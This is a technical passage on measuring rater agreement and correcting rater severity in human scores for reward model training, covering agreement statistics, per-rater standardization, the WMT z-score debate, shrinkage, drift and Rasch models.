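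The **intraclass correlation** can separate severity from the rest. It splits the variation in scores into three parts: differences in quality between responses, differences in severity between raters, and whatever is left over. Its two main forms for a single rater's score are:

consistency = quality / (quality + leftover)

absolute agreement = quality / (quality + severity + leftover)

In the running example, the estimated variances are 1.41 for quality, 2.98 for severity and 0.52 for the leftover. Consistency is therefore 1.41 / 1.93, or 0.73, and absolute agreement is 1.41 / 4.91, or 0.29. Severity accounts for about 61% of the total variance, more than twice as much as quality.

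The residual variance in both forms combines differences in how much of the scale raters use with carelessness and real disagreement. Both figures also fall when the responses vary less in quality, as when a team scores only good ones, even if the raters are as careful as before.

**Krippendorff's alpha** equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing scores, and its ordinal version uses only the order of the categories. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used that version because its annotators rated on a 5-point scale and didn't all see the same items. Alpha suits most reward model projects for the same reasons.

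Alpha can be misleading when nearly all scores are the same. Suppose two raters each score 100 responses, giving one response a 3 and the rest a 4, but they give the 3 to different responses. They agree on 98% of responses, yet alpha is about zero because two raters who each placed one 3 at random would agree about as often. The raters may be reliable, but we can't tell from responses that nearly all get the same score.

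**Kendall's W** compares only the order of the responses. One replaces each rater's scores with ranks, adds up the ranks for each response, and measures how far the totals spread out. With m raters, n responses and S for the sum of the squared distances between the totals and their average, the formula without ties is:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

W is 1 if all raters produce the same order. Random orders from m raters give an average W of 1/m, or 0.33 for three raters, so a W of 0.4 from three raters indicates poor agreement. The value of 0.87 in the table includes the standard correction for ties.

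Severity doesn't affect W, and neither does range use unless it creates ties. Calculating W also requires every rater to rank the same responses, so in the 12-rater plan a team could calculate it for the known items or for two raters at a time. Calculating W across prompts can also overstate how well raters agree. Everyone in the example puts B1 above C1, but those responses answer different prompts and will never form a preference pair. Within prompt C, the raters split three ways. For preference data, the team should also count how often raters agree on the order of responses to the same prompt.

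Teams often judge these numbers by conventional cut-offs. *SPOT* (2025), a study that labelled French online conversations, cites 0.8 as the level for strong reliability on alpha, and 0.61 as the start of "substantial" agreement on a version of kappa for several raters. By the alpha cut-off, a team would reject the three raters in the running example, whose alpha is 0.12, although shifting their scores would fix most of the disagreement. *SPOT* also recalculated its figures on 500 random resamples of the data to see how much they varied. For 500 items, it reported raw agreement of 90.7%, with a 95% interval from 88.3% to 93.1%. Resampling takes little compute and is worth copying, particularly for small sets of shared items.

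High agreement doesn't prove that the scores are right, either. Harvey and colleagues point out that annotators can all misread a concept in the same way. If every rater is impressed by confident answers and none checks the facts, all the statistics above will look good.

### High rank agreement with low absolute agreement

Comparing a rank-based statistic with an absolute one shows whether calibration is likely to help. If raters order responses alike but give them different scores, they mostly differ in how they use the scale. If they disagree on the order too, calibration will probably help little, because the cause is more likely inconsistency, real disagreement or responses too similar to rank.

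Raters 1 and 2 clearly use the scale differently. They never give the same response the same score, yet neither scores A2 above A1 or B2 above B1. The six responses form 15 pairs, including pairs across prompts. Rater 1 gives the two responses different scores in 11 of these pairs. Rater 2 orders ten of those 11 the same way and ties the other.

The painting specialists show a milder version of this pattern. Zhao and colleagues report a Kendall's W of 0.697 for the specialists' scores, equivalent to an average rank correlation of 0.62 between two specialists. All five members of a panel gave a painting the same score only 5.7% of the time, and at least four did so 23.1% of the time. Exact agreement among five people is a strict test, and random scoring would produce it only 0.16% of the time. But with a W of 0.697, the specialists also disagreed somewhat about the order of the paintings,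 so correcting for differences in how they used the scale wouldn't make them unanimous. They ordered the paintings more consistently when they compared them in pairs.

### Agreement after training with a rubric

The study by Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, is much closer to reward model work. They wrote 90 prompts about Korean culture and knowledge, collected responses from 31 language models, and had two of 15 annotators score each response from 1 to 5. The annotators were native Korean speakers with university degrees. They had 30 minutes of training, a scoring rubric and a reference answer that represented a 5, and they had to justify every score.

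| Difference between the two scores | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| None | 52.2% |
| One point | 30.7% |
| Two points or more | 17.1% |

The paper defines the last group inconsistently, as a gap "bigger than two" points in one sentence and as two points or more in another. Only the second definition makes the shares add up to 100%. The main text also has slightly different figures, with 83.85% of responses within one point and 8.36% more than two points apart.

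Two people scoring at random on a 5-point scale would match 20% of the time and land within one point of each other 52% of the time. The annotators did much better, but their agreement was still disappointing given how much help they had. They agreed most often on the worst responses and least often on the best. A rubric may make failures easy to recognize but leave more room for opinion about what deserves a 5.

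These percentages don't show why the scores differed. One strict annotator and one lenient one could produce many one-point gaps without disagreeing about the order of any responses. Careless work accounts for some of the larger gaps. Son and colleagues found that these often came from annotators who gave several responses the same score after a very quick look, or who spent more than 1,000 seconds on a single response. Separating the causes would require each annotator's average, spread and repeat scores.

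Son and colleagues treated scores one point apart as agreement and averaged them, and excluded responses with larger gaps. That is reasonable for building a test set with clear answers, but it would be a poor way to check raters before calibration. A rater who was always exactly one point harsher than a colleague would appear to agree perfectly. When a rater is two or three points harsher, as Rater 2 is, excluding large gaps would also remove the best evidence of that severity.

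### Scoring the same response twice

Having raters score the same items twice shows how much of the difference between raters is due to inconsistency, since one person's severity is unlikely to change much within a day. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, annotators re-rated some items after a long delay, and every new rating was within one point of the original on a 5-point scale.

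Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, are more pessimistic, arguing that the responses collected for RLHF often reflect no settled preference. One of their sources is PRISM, a dataset in which people scored language models' responses on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which the same person scored an identical response from the same model more than once, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. One person scored the same routine reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

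The researchers selected the 44 cases for having gaps of at least 15 points, so the cases show that large inconsistencies happen, but not how often. The paper's broader figures don't establish the frequency either. It reports two very different inconsistency rates for PRISM, 19.91% of 683 similar pairs and 54.94% of 43,933, with the same similarity cut-off and 15-point threshold. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs behind the lower rate had identical responses. The others aren't true repeats, and a person can fairly give two different responses different scores.

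Ghafouri and colleagues also sorted the 44 cases by likely cause. They judged that the rater had no real opinion to express in 25 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14, such as when a neutral answer could seem either balanced or evasive. The 25 included all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges. The researchers inferred these causes from the content without asking the raters, so the split is an interpretation. Still, it suggests leaving small talk out of a scoring project, since a fine-grained score for a greeting means very little.

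A second dataset, PluriHarms, gives a rate of inconsistency that doesn't depend on selecting inconsistent cases. People scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100, including three pairs that the researchers considered the same request in different words. Scores within a pair differed by up to 15 points in 70.8% of cases, by 16 to 30 in 12.5%, and by more than 30 in 16.7%. The share of large differences ranged from 5% for harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives to 24.2% for requests about tampering with a nuclear reactor. But the average scores for the two reactor prompts also differed by about 15 points. Raters as a group apparently saw one wording as more dangerous, which individual carelessness can't easily explain.

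The paper's advice on thresholds is separate from these findings, and the authors offer it only as a starting point.

| Scale | Consistent | Marginal | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0 or 1 apart | 2 apart | 3 or more apart |
| 100 points | Up to 15 apart | 16 to 30 apart | More than 30 apart |

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. The 12-rater plan, with 20 repeats for every 400 ordinary scores, just meets this. Twenty repeats give only a rough estimate of a rater's consistency. If a rater is consistent 80% of the time, the observed rate could easily fall between about 60% and 95%.

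The paper gives no thresholds for an 8-point scale. Converting its 5-point and 100-point thresholds in proportion to the scale's range would make a one-point difference consistent and a two-point difference marginal. A three-point difference would be inconsistent under the 100-point rule but marginal under the 5-point rule. Teams could instead follow another of the paper's suggestions and measure how much attentive raters vary on responses whose quality is obvious, then set the limit somewhat above that.

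A simple pass rate can make bad raters look acceptable. If scores within one point of each other count as consistent, someone who scores at random on a 5-point scale will be consistent on 52% of repeats, and someone who gives everything a 3 will be consistent on all of them. The team should therefore check whether a rater's first and second scores are correlated, as well as how far apart they are.

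Removing inconsistent raters can also shift the average score. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half. The size of this effect is uncertain because PluriHarms measured consistency by how much a rater's scores varied among prompts on the same theme, and some of that variation reflects real differences between the prompts. A team that drops raters should still check how the averages change.

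For preference pairs, a rater's consistency in ordering responses matters more than consistency in the scores themselves. When a rater scores two responses again and each score changes by one point, the preference can stay the same, as when 7 and 5 become 6 and 4, or reverse, as when 7 and 6 become 6 and 7. The 12-rater plan repeats five whole prompts with four responses each, so the team can check 30 such pairs per rater. As a rough benchmark, the painting specialists gave the same answer between 78.3% and 93.3% of the time when they repeated 30 side-by-side comparisons each.

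## Correcting each rater's scores with simple transformations

The simplest way to put raters on a common scale is to compare each score with the same rater's other scores. A 4 is high for Rater 2, whose average is 3.17, while a 6 is the lowest score Rater 1 gave. Four common corrections do this with formulas simple enough for a spreadsheet. They all require raters to have seen responses of similar quality, and they distort scores the most when that isn't true.

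### The formulas

In these formulas, x is a score, m is the rater's mean and s is the rater's standard deviation.

**Centring** subtracts the rater's mean from each score:

centred score = x − m

This removes severity, assuming a harsh rater is equally harsh about every response. It doesn't correct for range use, so Rater 2's wider gaps still count for more in an average.

**Z-scores** also divide by the rater's standard deviation, which gives every rater a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

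z = (x − m) / s

Dividing by the rater's standard deviation s assumes that a narrow spread comes from the rater's habits, not from the responses being similar in quality. Z-scores also keep the shape of a rater's distribution, so a rater who gives only 1s and 8s still has only two distinct scores afterwards.

**Min-max rescaling** places each score between the rater's own lowest and highest:

rescaled score = (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

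Min-max rescaling assumes that every rater's lowest score means the same quality, and so does every rater's highest. Its weakness is that it depends entirely on those two scores. Suppose a rater has given 400 scores between 2 and 6, with a mean of 4, and then enters an 8 by accident. The rescaled value of a 5 falls from 0.75 to 0.50, although the rater's mean moves by only 0.01. Raters who score more items are also more likely to use an extreme score at least once, so their ranges tend to be wider for that reason alone.

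**Smoothed percentiles** use only the order of a rater's scores:

p = (share of the rater's scores below x) + half of (share equal to x)

Rater 2 gave six scores, of which four were below 4 and one was equal to 4. Smoothing counts the equal score as half, so a 4 from Rater 2 has a percentile of 4.5/6, or 0.75. Teams can then apply the inverse normal function, also called the probit, which finds the point on a bell curve with that share of the area to its left. It turns 0.5 into 0 and 0.75 into +0.67. Without the smoothing, a rater's highest score would have a percentile of 1, for which the function is infinite.

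Unlike centring and z-scores, percentiles don't depend on which numbers the scale's designer gave the categories. But they discard the size of the gaps between scores. A rater who scores three responses 2, 3 and 8 gets the same percentiles as one who scores them 5, 6 and 7, even if the 8 was for an outstanding answer. Percentiles also force every rater's scores into much the same distribution, which is right only if the quality of the responses was distributed similarly for each rater.

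A variant called quantile mapping returns the result to the original scale. It finds a score's percentile among that rater's scores and replaces the score with the one at the same percentile in a reference set, such as all the raters' scores combined.

All these corrections keep the order and ties in each rater's own scores, although quantile mapping can add new ties. So they can change which response wins only when a team compares or averages scores from different raters.

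### Working through A1 and A2

In the earlier case where only Rater 2 scored A1 and only Rater 1 scored A2, the raw scores wrongly put A2 ahead, but every correction ranks A1 first.

| Method | A1, from Rater 2 | A2, from Rater 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 4 | 6 |
| Centring | +0.83 | −0.67 |
| Z-score | +0.53 | −0.89 |
| Min-max rescaling | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Smoothed percentile | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Percentile, then inverse normal | +0.67 | −0.67 |
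| Quantile mapping to all 18 scores | 6 | 3 |

These values use all six of each rater's scores. Without the two scores that wouldn't exist in this scenario, the centred values become +0.40 and −0.60, and A1 still ranks first.

Only quantile mapping gives results that look like scores on the 8-point scale, and even those are relative to what this group of raters usually gives. After any of these corrections, a high number means "good by this rater's standards" and no longer shows whether a user could rely on the response. A team should therefore also keep the raw scores.

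The choice of formula can also decide a close pair. C1 and C2 both average 4.0 across the three raters, and they still tie after centring or after averaging the percentiles. With z-scores, C1 leads by 0.04 because Rater 3, who prefers C1, has a smaller standard deviation than Rater 2, who prefers C2, so a one-point difference in Rater 3's scores counts slightly more. Min-max rescaling also puts C1 ahead, as does applying the inverse normal function before averaging instead of after. The raters' judgments are the same under every formula, so C1's lead is not evidence that it is better.

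### When raters score different material

Suppose two raters are equally severe and always give a response its true quality. One sees responses with qualities of 6, 7 and 8, and the other sees 2, 3 and 4. Their raw scores are already comparable, and centring ruins them:

| True quality | Rater's mean | Centred score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | −1 |
| 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 8 | 7 | +1 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
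| 4 | 3 | +1 |

The 7 and the 3 are now equal, and the 4 ranks above the 7. Z-scores, min-max rescaling and percentiles have the same problem, because they also compare a score only with the rater's other scores. A cleverer formula of this kind can't help, because the raters' scores alone don't show whether a high average comes from a lenient rater or good responses.

A reward model team could cause this problem by giving one rater all of a new model's responses and another rater all of the old model's. Centring each rater's scores would set both models' averages to 0, however much better the new model was. The new model would then win only about half of the pairs built across the two raters.

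Random assignment protects against this, provided each rater scores enough responses. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the mean of 400 randomly assigned scores is accurate to within about 0.15 points, or about 0.25 points if responses to the same prompt tend to be similar. The mean of 20 scores could be off by 0.67 points, and centring would add that error to all of the rater's scores.

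### The dispute over machine translation rankings

The longest record of per-rater standardization comes from WMT, an annual machine translation conference that ranks submitted systems by human judgments. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, recount that the organizers were already normalizing 5-point scores in 2006 because annotators used the scale differently. The organizers switched to rankings two years later, partly because annotators agreed with each other more when ranking.

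Absolute scores returned with direct assessment, which Graham and colleagues introduced in 2013. Annotators rate each translation from 0 to 100 on a slider. WMT tried the method in 2016, made it the main method in 2017, and based the official rankings on z-scores calculated separately from each annotator's ratings.

The main criticism of this practice, made by Knowles (2021) in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, is that a translation's z-score depends on the other translations in the batch. For example, in a batch with scores of 25, 50, 50 and 75, a 50 has a z-score of 0. Replacing one of the 50s changes the other's z-score, even though the annotator's opinion of that translation stays the same. The z-score rises to +0.39 if the replacement is a deliberately damaged translation that scores 0, and falls to −0.39 if it is an excellent translation that scores 100.

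In some WMT evaluations, annotators scored individual sentences in random order, and nearly every batch included translations from every system. From 2019, many annotators scored sentences within whole documents, each translated by a single system. A batch of about 100 sentences could then include only a few systems, so some systems shared batches with strong competitors more often than others did.

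Knowles tested whether this mattered by deleting one group of translations, recalculating the z-scores, and checking whether the remaining systems kept their order.

| Translations removed | Rankings changed, separate sentences | Rankings changed, sentences within documents |
|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 |
| Lowest-ranked system | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 |
| Highest-ranked system | 0 of 21 | 17 of 25 |

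Many of these changes were small, such as two similar systems swapping places, but some affected the published conclusions. In 12 of the 25 document-based rankings, but only one of the 21 based on separate sentences, removing the human translations changed which groups of systems differed significantly. In a deliberately chosen English–German case, lowering only the human translations' scores moved one system from just below a rival to significantly above it.

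This is good evidence that WMT's z-scores depended on which systems shared a batch, but it doesn't show that raw scores would have been more accurate. Deleting one system can't change the raw averages of the others, so raw scores would pass this test even if all the harsh annotators had been assigned to one system.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, examined when standardizing helps. They had professional translators mark errors in translations and used a formula to convert the marks to scores. From nearly 140,000 sentence-level ratings, they simulated many evaluations and checked how often a repeat gave the same ranking. They recommend z-scores only weakly, because the clearest gains came in designs they advise against, such as those that split the translations of one text among several annotators. They strongly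 recommend giving all the translations of a text to the same annotator. A reward model team that has one rater score all the responses to a prompt already follows that advice and can expect less benefit from standardizing.

### Calibrating on a shared set

The correction works better when it is based on a set of responses that every rater scores. The team calculates each rater's mean and standard deviation from that set alone and uses them to correct all the rater's other scores. Because the set is the same for everyone, differences between the means can't come from the material. Knowles proposes this for WMT but cautions that annotators may score differently once they move on to a different kind of material.

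In 2022, WMT collected scores from annotators who all rated the same sentences in the same order, with up to 100 sentences for each of six language pairs. Knowles and Lo used these scores to see how raters still differ under those conditions. One English–Japanese annotator never scored below 52, while most of the others gave some scores below 25. Z-scores can correct a difference like that if the annotators otherwise agree.

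They can't fix the differently shaped score distributions that Knowles and Lo also found. Of one annotator's 100 scores, 53 were between 98 and 100, 31 between 66 and 69, and 14 between 31 and 34, with almost nothing between these clusters. The clusters lay close to tick marks on the slider, so this annotator was in effect using a scale with only a few points. Percentiles are a better choice when some raters use a rough scale and others a fine one, since they make the two comparable.

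A shared set takes up only a small fraction of each rater's work when raters score many sentences. For English–Chinese, where the median rater scored 3,600 other sentences, a shared set of 100 was about 3% of the work. For English–Japanese, where the median was 800, it was about 11%. Scores on the shared set add little to the number of different translations covered, because every rater scores the same ones.

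In the 12-rater plan described earlier, everyone scores only 20 items in common, enough to estimate a rater's severity to within roughly half a point. If the team assigned prompts at random, each rater's 400 ordinary scores give a more precise estimate. Those 20 items are still useful as a check, because if the two estimates differ by much more than half a point, the rater probably had an unusual batch or treated the 20 items differently. The plan also has many responses that only two raters share, and using them properly requires a statistical model that estimates severity and quality together.

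### Raters with few scores

A rater who has scored six responses with an average of 3, in a group that averages 5, may be harsh or may have had six bad responses. Subtracting the full two-point difference assumes the first. A safer method, called shrinkage, moves the rater's mean part of the way towards the group's:

adjusted mean = w × (rater's mean) + (1 − w) × (group mean), where w = n / (n + k)

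Here n is the number of scores, and k is the variance of scores within a rater divided by the variance in severity between raters. If one rater's scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 and severity has a standard deviation of 0.5 across raters, k is 2.25/0.25, or 9. The weight w is then 0.40 for six scores, 0.69 for 20 and 0.98 for 400. The new rater's adjusted mean is 0.40 × 3 + 0.60 × 5, or 4.2, so the team corrects for 0.8 points of severity instead of two.

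How much to shrink depends on how different the raters are. In the running example, the variance in severity is 2.98 and the variance within a rater is 1.93, so k is only 0.65. Even six scores get a weight of 0.90, because when raters differ this much, a low average is probably due to the rater.

Standard deviations need shrinking as well, since one estimated from 20 scores is typically off by around 16%. With fewer than 20 scores, I would only centre them, using a shrunken mean. Percentiles from six scores are too coarse to be worth calculating.

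### Raters who barely vary their scores

Z-scores and min-max rescaling don't work for a rater who gives every response a 7, because both would require dividing by zero. Centring turns all of this rater's scores into 0, and smoothed percentiles turn them all into 0.5, but including these values distorts averages across raters. If two other raters each give a response a centred score of +1.5, adding this rater's 0 lowers the average to +1.0, while a response with the same two scores that this rater didn't see keeps its average of +1.5. It is simpler to leave the rater out, as WMT's scoring procedure did with annotators whose standard deviation was zero.

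Raters whose scores hardly vary cause more trouble than those whose scores don't vary at all, because the formulas still give a result. Knowles and Lo describe an annotator who put all 100 scores between 83 and 87. The standard deviation of those scores is 0.78, so standardizing stretches this four-point range to more than five standard deviations. Earlier work on direct assessment had noted that one point might be just six pixels on the screen, so after standardizing, a slight movement of the hand could look like a strong opinion.

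The team can prevent this by setting a minimum standard deviation and not dividing by anything smaller. It should also check how the rater scored items already known to differ clearly in quality. If the rater gave those the same score too, the rater's scores on ordinary items are probably of little use.

### Drift

If a rater's scoring changes over a project, correcting it by a single mean is wrong for most of the project. The rater from the previous section began 0.2 points above the agreed scores and ended 0.8 below. If the change was steady, the rater's scores were 0.3 points too low on average. Adding 0.3 to every score leaves the first week's scores half a point too high and the last week's half a point too low.

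To correct for drift, scores can be standardized by time block, using the rater's mean and standard deviation for each week or fortnight. All the responses to one prompt should stay in the same block, or the correction could reverse their order. The blocks also need to be large. With 67 scores a week, a rater's weekly mean is accurate only to within about 0.36 points, so weekly blocks can add more error than a slow drift would. Shrinking each block's mean towards the rater's overall mean is a reasonable compromise.

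Standardizing by time block also causes errors when the material differs between blocks. If the model being trained improves and its newer responses arrive in later weeks, standardizing by week will erase the improvement. One of WMT's annotation tools recorded a separate identity for each batch of work instead of each person, so the organizers accidentally standardized within very small blocks. Knowles suggests normalizing by annotator instead, but points out that this doesn't solve the problem unless annotators also see comparable material.

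### How much the corrections help

*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) describes an early experiment that used standardized scores in training. The experiment used 800 German–English translations of TED talks, grouped into 400 pairs. Sixteen students scored individual translations on a 5-point scale, and 14 students chose between the two translations in each pair.

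Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.23 for the raw scores and 0.24 for the pairwise choices. Converting each rater's scores to z-scores raised it to 0.28. The researchers found the gain over raw scores statistically significant, but not the difference from pairwise choices. Some gain was expected because differences in severity lower alpha. But the gain was small, so most of the disagreement must have come from something other than severity and range use.

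Inconsistent raters apparently caused much of the disagreement. When Kreutzer and colleagues kept only the eight raters who agreed best with their own earlier scores, alpha for the standardized scores rose to 0.51. They picked the cut-off after seeing the results, so 0.51 is probably too high, but the increase is far larger than the one from z-scores.

They then trained two models to estimate translation quality. One predicted the standardized scores, averaged across raters, and the other was a Bradley-Terry model trained on the pairwise choices. The correlation between estimated quality and the amount of editing a translation needed to match a human one was −0.22 for the model trained on scores and −0.13 for the model trained on pairs (more negative is better). Using the score-trained model as a reward raised a translation system's BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations,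 from 27.0 to 28.1, while using the pair-trained model raised it to 27.8.

The experiment can't show that standardization caused this result, because the researchers didn't train a model on unstandardized scores for comparison. When they repeated the comparison with simulated feedback, which had no human raters and so no rater severity, the gap was even wider, at −0.26 against −0.13. Something about the training methods or the form of the data must therefore explain at least part of the difference. Such comparisons remained rare. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) noted that well-known work on summarization had used pairwise preferences without evaluating how reliable they were.

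*ReasonEdit* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses percentiles to correct raters' scores. Five raters scored 113,898 model-written critiques of edited images on a 1-to-5 scale for logic, accuracy and usefulness. The researchers excluded one rater, who gave mostly high scores with almost no variation. They converted the others' scores to smoothed percentiles, averaged these across raters, and applied the inverse normal function to get training targets for a reward model.

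Chen and colleagues chose percentiles over z-scores because the raw scores weren't normally distributed. However, z-scores can be calculated for any distribution with some spread. A stronger reason to use percentiles is that they correct for differences in the shape of raters' distributions, which z-scores don't. In a leave-one-out test, Chen and colleagues found percentiles only "slightly superior" to raw averages and z-scores.

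Their data also suited percentiles unusually well because all four remaining raters scored every critique, so differences in material couldn't distort the results. A project whose raters see different responses has less reason to expect even a slight gain. Hurried scoring may also have limited the benefit. The four raters spent about 900 hours on the work, and if that was their combined time, each critique got about seven seconds for three scores.

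Quantile mapping has shown larger effects with language models as raters. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) had models score essays, summaries and other texts, then used 200 human-scored examples to map the results to the human score distribution. On student essays, their full system with GPT-4o mini reached a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.71 with the human scores, compared with 0.66 without the mapping, but the error margins were wide enough that the difference could be due to chance. Removing the mapping also lowered agreement on the other three datasets, by 0.04 to 0.11.

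Hong and colleagues also applied their whole calibration step, including the mapping, to scores the model gave in response to a plain prompt for a number. On the essays, this arithmetic alone raised kappa substantially, from 0.46 to 0.54, but it closed only about a third of the gap to the full system, in which the model had to answer a checklist and cite evidence before scoring.

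## Estimating severity and quality together with a statistical model

Centring can't separate a rater's severity from the quality of the responses that rater happened to see. But when two raters score the same response differently, the difference must come from the raters. A statistical model uses these differences on shared responses to estimate each rater's severity and each response's quality at the same time.

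### The additive model

The simplest such model treats a score as a sum:

score = quality of the item + rater's offset + noise

The offset is positive for a lenient rater and negative for a severe one. Noise covers everything else, including inattention and real disagreement. Suppose raters X and Y have scored three items between them:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater X | 7 | 5 | – |
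| Rater Y | – | 3 | 6 |

Item 2 is the only item both X and Y rated, and Y scored it two points lower. If Y is always two points harsher, item 3 would score 8 on X's scale and rank above item 1, even though item 3's raw score is lower.

With more raters and items, no set of offsets will fit every score exactly. Software therefore finds the qualities and offsets that minimise the sum of squared differences between actual and predicted scores. When every rater scores every item, this gives the same result as centring, so the model is worth using only when raters score different items.

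One shared item is weak evidence about severity. If the noise in a single score has a standard deviation of 1 point, the gap between two raters on one item has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41 points. Averaging the gap over n shared items reduces this to √(2/n).

| Shared items | Typical error in the gap between two raters |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.71 |
| 9 | 0.47 |
| 36 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.14 |

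With this much noise, X and Y could well be equally severe. The comparison of items 1 and 3 is even less certain, because those two scores also contain noise. Item 3's one-point lead has a typical error of 2 points, so the chance that item 3 is better is only about 69%. Even if the team knew the exact difference in severity between the raters, the chance would rise only to 76%, because each item would still have only one score.

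Raters can also be linked through other raters. If X shares items with Y, and Y shares items with Z, adding the two gaps in severity gives the gap between X and Z, though the errors add up too. In the 12-rater plan described earlier, each pair of raters shares at least 36 responses, which alone gives an error of 0.24 points. Adding the indirect links through the other ten raters cuts the error to about 0.10. Comparing two raters' averages over 400 randomly assigned responses would be about as accurate, but the additive model doesn't need random assignment. The 0.10 figure is correct only if a rater's errors on the four responses to a prompt are independent. If raters are sometimes harsh on a whole prompt, the real error is larger.

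### Groups of raters with no shared items

Suppose X and Y score only items 1 to 3, while two other raters, V and W, score only items 4 to 6. We can add any number of points to the quality of items 4 to 6, subtract the same number from V's and W's offsets, and leave every predicted score unchanged. More scores within each group wouldn't help, because the same adjustment would leave their predicted values unchanged too.

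Winsteps, which publishes software for analyzing ratings, illustrates the problem with an imaginary example in which raters from California and New York score only their own state's students. California's students average 3.7 and New York's 3.5. The difference could mean that California's students are better, or that its raters were more lenient.

Comparing the two groups requires an extra assumption. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness* describes three:

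- The groups face the same standard, which in this case would mean that the raters are equally severe on average.
- The two sets of items have the same average quality, which is reasonable if the team assigned them at random.
- One item from each set is equally good, in the opinion of experts who have looked at both.

The page suggests trying more than one assumption to see which gives the most sensible results. *Judging Plans and Facets* points out that using raw scores also means making an assumption, namely that all judges are equally severe.

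It is much better to find the gap while raters are still working, because V can then close it by scoring a few of X's items. If nobody notices in time, comparisons within each group are still valid, as are preference pairs in which the same rater scored both responses.

Very few links between judges are enough to make the estimates unique. Winsteps' *Judging Plans and Experimental Designs* describes a plan in which 32 students each wrote three essays, and each essay was rated once, with a different judge for each of a student's essays. The 12 judges gave 96 ratings in total, 8% of the full design, and were linked only through the students they had in common. With so few ratings, the estimates had low precision. A reward model team can't easily copy this plan, because it assumes that a student's ability carries over from one essay to the next, whereas the team wants to know the quality of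 each response separately.

### From scores to thresholds

The additive model treats the steps on a scale as equal and can predict scores that don't exist. If Y had given item 3 a 7 instead of a 6, the model would have predicted a 9 on X's 8-point scale. Ordinal models avoid both problems by assuming that latent quality is continuous and that each rater divides it with a series of thresholds. An 8-point scale has seven thresholds, and a rater gives a 6 when the perceived quality is between the fifth and the sixth. A severe rater's thresholds are all higher than other people's, while a rater who avoids extreme scores has outer thresholds far from the middle.

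The many-facet Rasch model is a widely used ordinal model, especially in language testing. The "facets" are the things that affect a score, such as the response, the rater and the criterion. Its formula compares the probabilities P of two neighboring scores, k and k − 1:

ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − α − τ(k)

Here θ is the latent quality of the response and α is the rater's severity. δ is the difficulty of the criterion, since raters may give high scores more readily for clarity than for accuracy, for example. It is omitted if there is only one overall score. The threshold τ(k) is the difficulty of getting a k instead of a k − 1. All four are in logits, or log odds, where 0 means an even chance.

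Suppose a response has a quality of 1.0, the difficulty is 0 and the threshold between 5 and 6 is 0.5. For a rater of average severity (0), the log odds of a 6 rather than a 5 are 0.5, so if the score is one of those two, the probability of a 6 is 62%. For a rater with a severity of 1.5, the log odds fall to −1.0 and the probability to 27%.

Only differences between these quantities affect the predictions, so the software has to fix the zero points. A common choice is to make the raters' severities average zero, do the same for the criteria, and have the thresholds sum to zero.

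The Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009) applies the model to 18 trained raters of a German writing exam, who scored essays on three criteria with a four-level scale. Their severities spanned 4.64 logits, almost a third of the range of the examinees' abilities. On the original scale, the harshest rater would give an average essay a 3.00 and the most lenient a 4.23, a difference of more than one level.

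Unlike centring, the model accounts for the quality of the essays each rater marked. Two of the raters had almost the same average score, 3.45 and 3.48, so centring would have treated them as equally severe. But the first had marked better essays. The model estimated that rater's severity at 1.83 logits and the other's at −1.02, which means they would give the same average essay 3.15 and 3.94 respectively.

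The benefit for preference pairs is smaller than this suggests. When the same raters have scored two responses on the same criteria, the Rasch model always ranks the one with the higher total score first, because the total holds all the information the model uses about quality. C1 and C2 in the running example both total 12, so they still tie. In the 12-rater plan, the same two raters score all four responses to a prompt, so fitting a Rasch model wouldn't change their order. The model would help if some scores were missing, if different raters had scored different responses to a prompt, or if the team wanted to compare responses across prompts.

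### Fit statistics for erratic raters

A fitted Rasch model predicts an average score for each rater and response, along with how much the score should vary. Dividing the gap between the real and expected score by the expected standard deviation gives a standardized residual, z. Two statistics summarize a rater's residuals:

outfit = average of z²

infit = sum of (score − expected score)² / sum of expected variances

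Infit and outfit should both be close to 1. A few scores far from the model's predictions can raise outfit sharply. For example, if 19 of a rater's 20 squared standardized residuals average 1 and the other score is three standard deviations from its predicted value, outfit rises to (19 + 9)/20, or 1.4. Infit gives more weight to scores with higher predicted variance, so it is better at detecting a rater who is inconsistent throughout.

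A common rule accepts infit and outfit values from 0.5 to 1.5, but some researchers use about 0.7 to 1.3. By the narrower range, one of the 18 exam raters was too erratic, with an infit of 1.39 and an outfit of 1.43, and another was borderline. The harshest rater was worth keeping because their ratings were consistent, with an infit of 0.93.

Values well below 1 mean the scores vary less than expected. The rater may be sticking to the middle of the scale or giving every criterion the same score. In that exam, pairs of raters marked the same essays, and the Council of Europe chapter warns that unusually predictable scores can also come from raters consulting each other.

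### A spread for each rater

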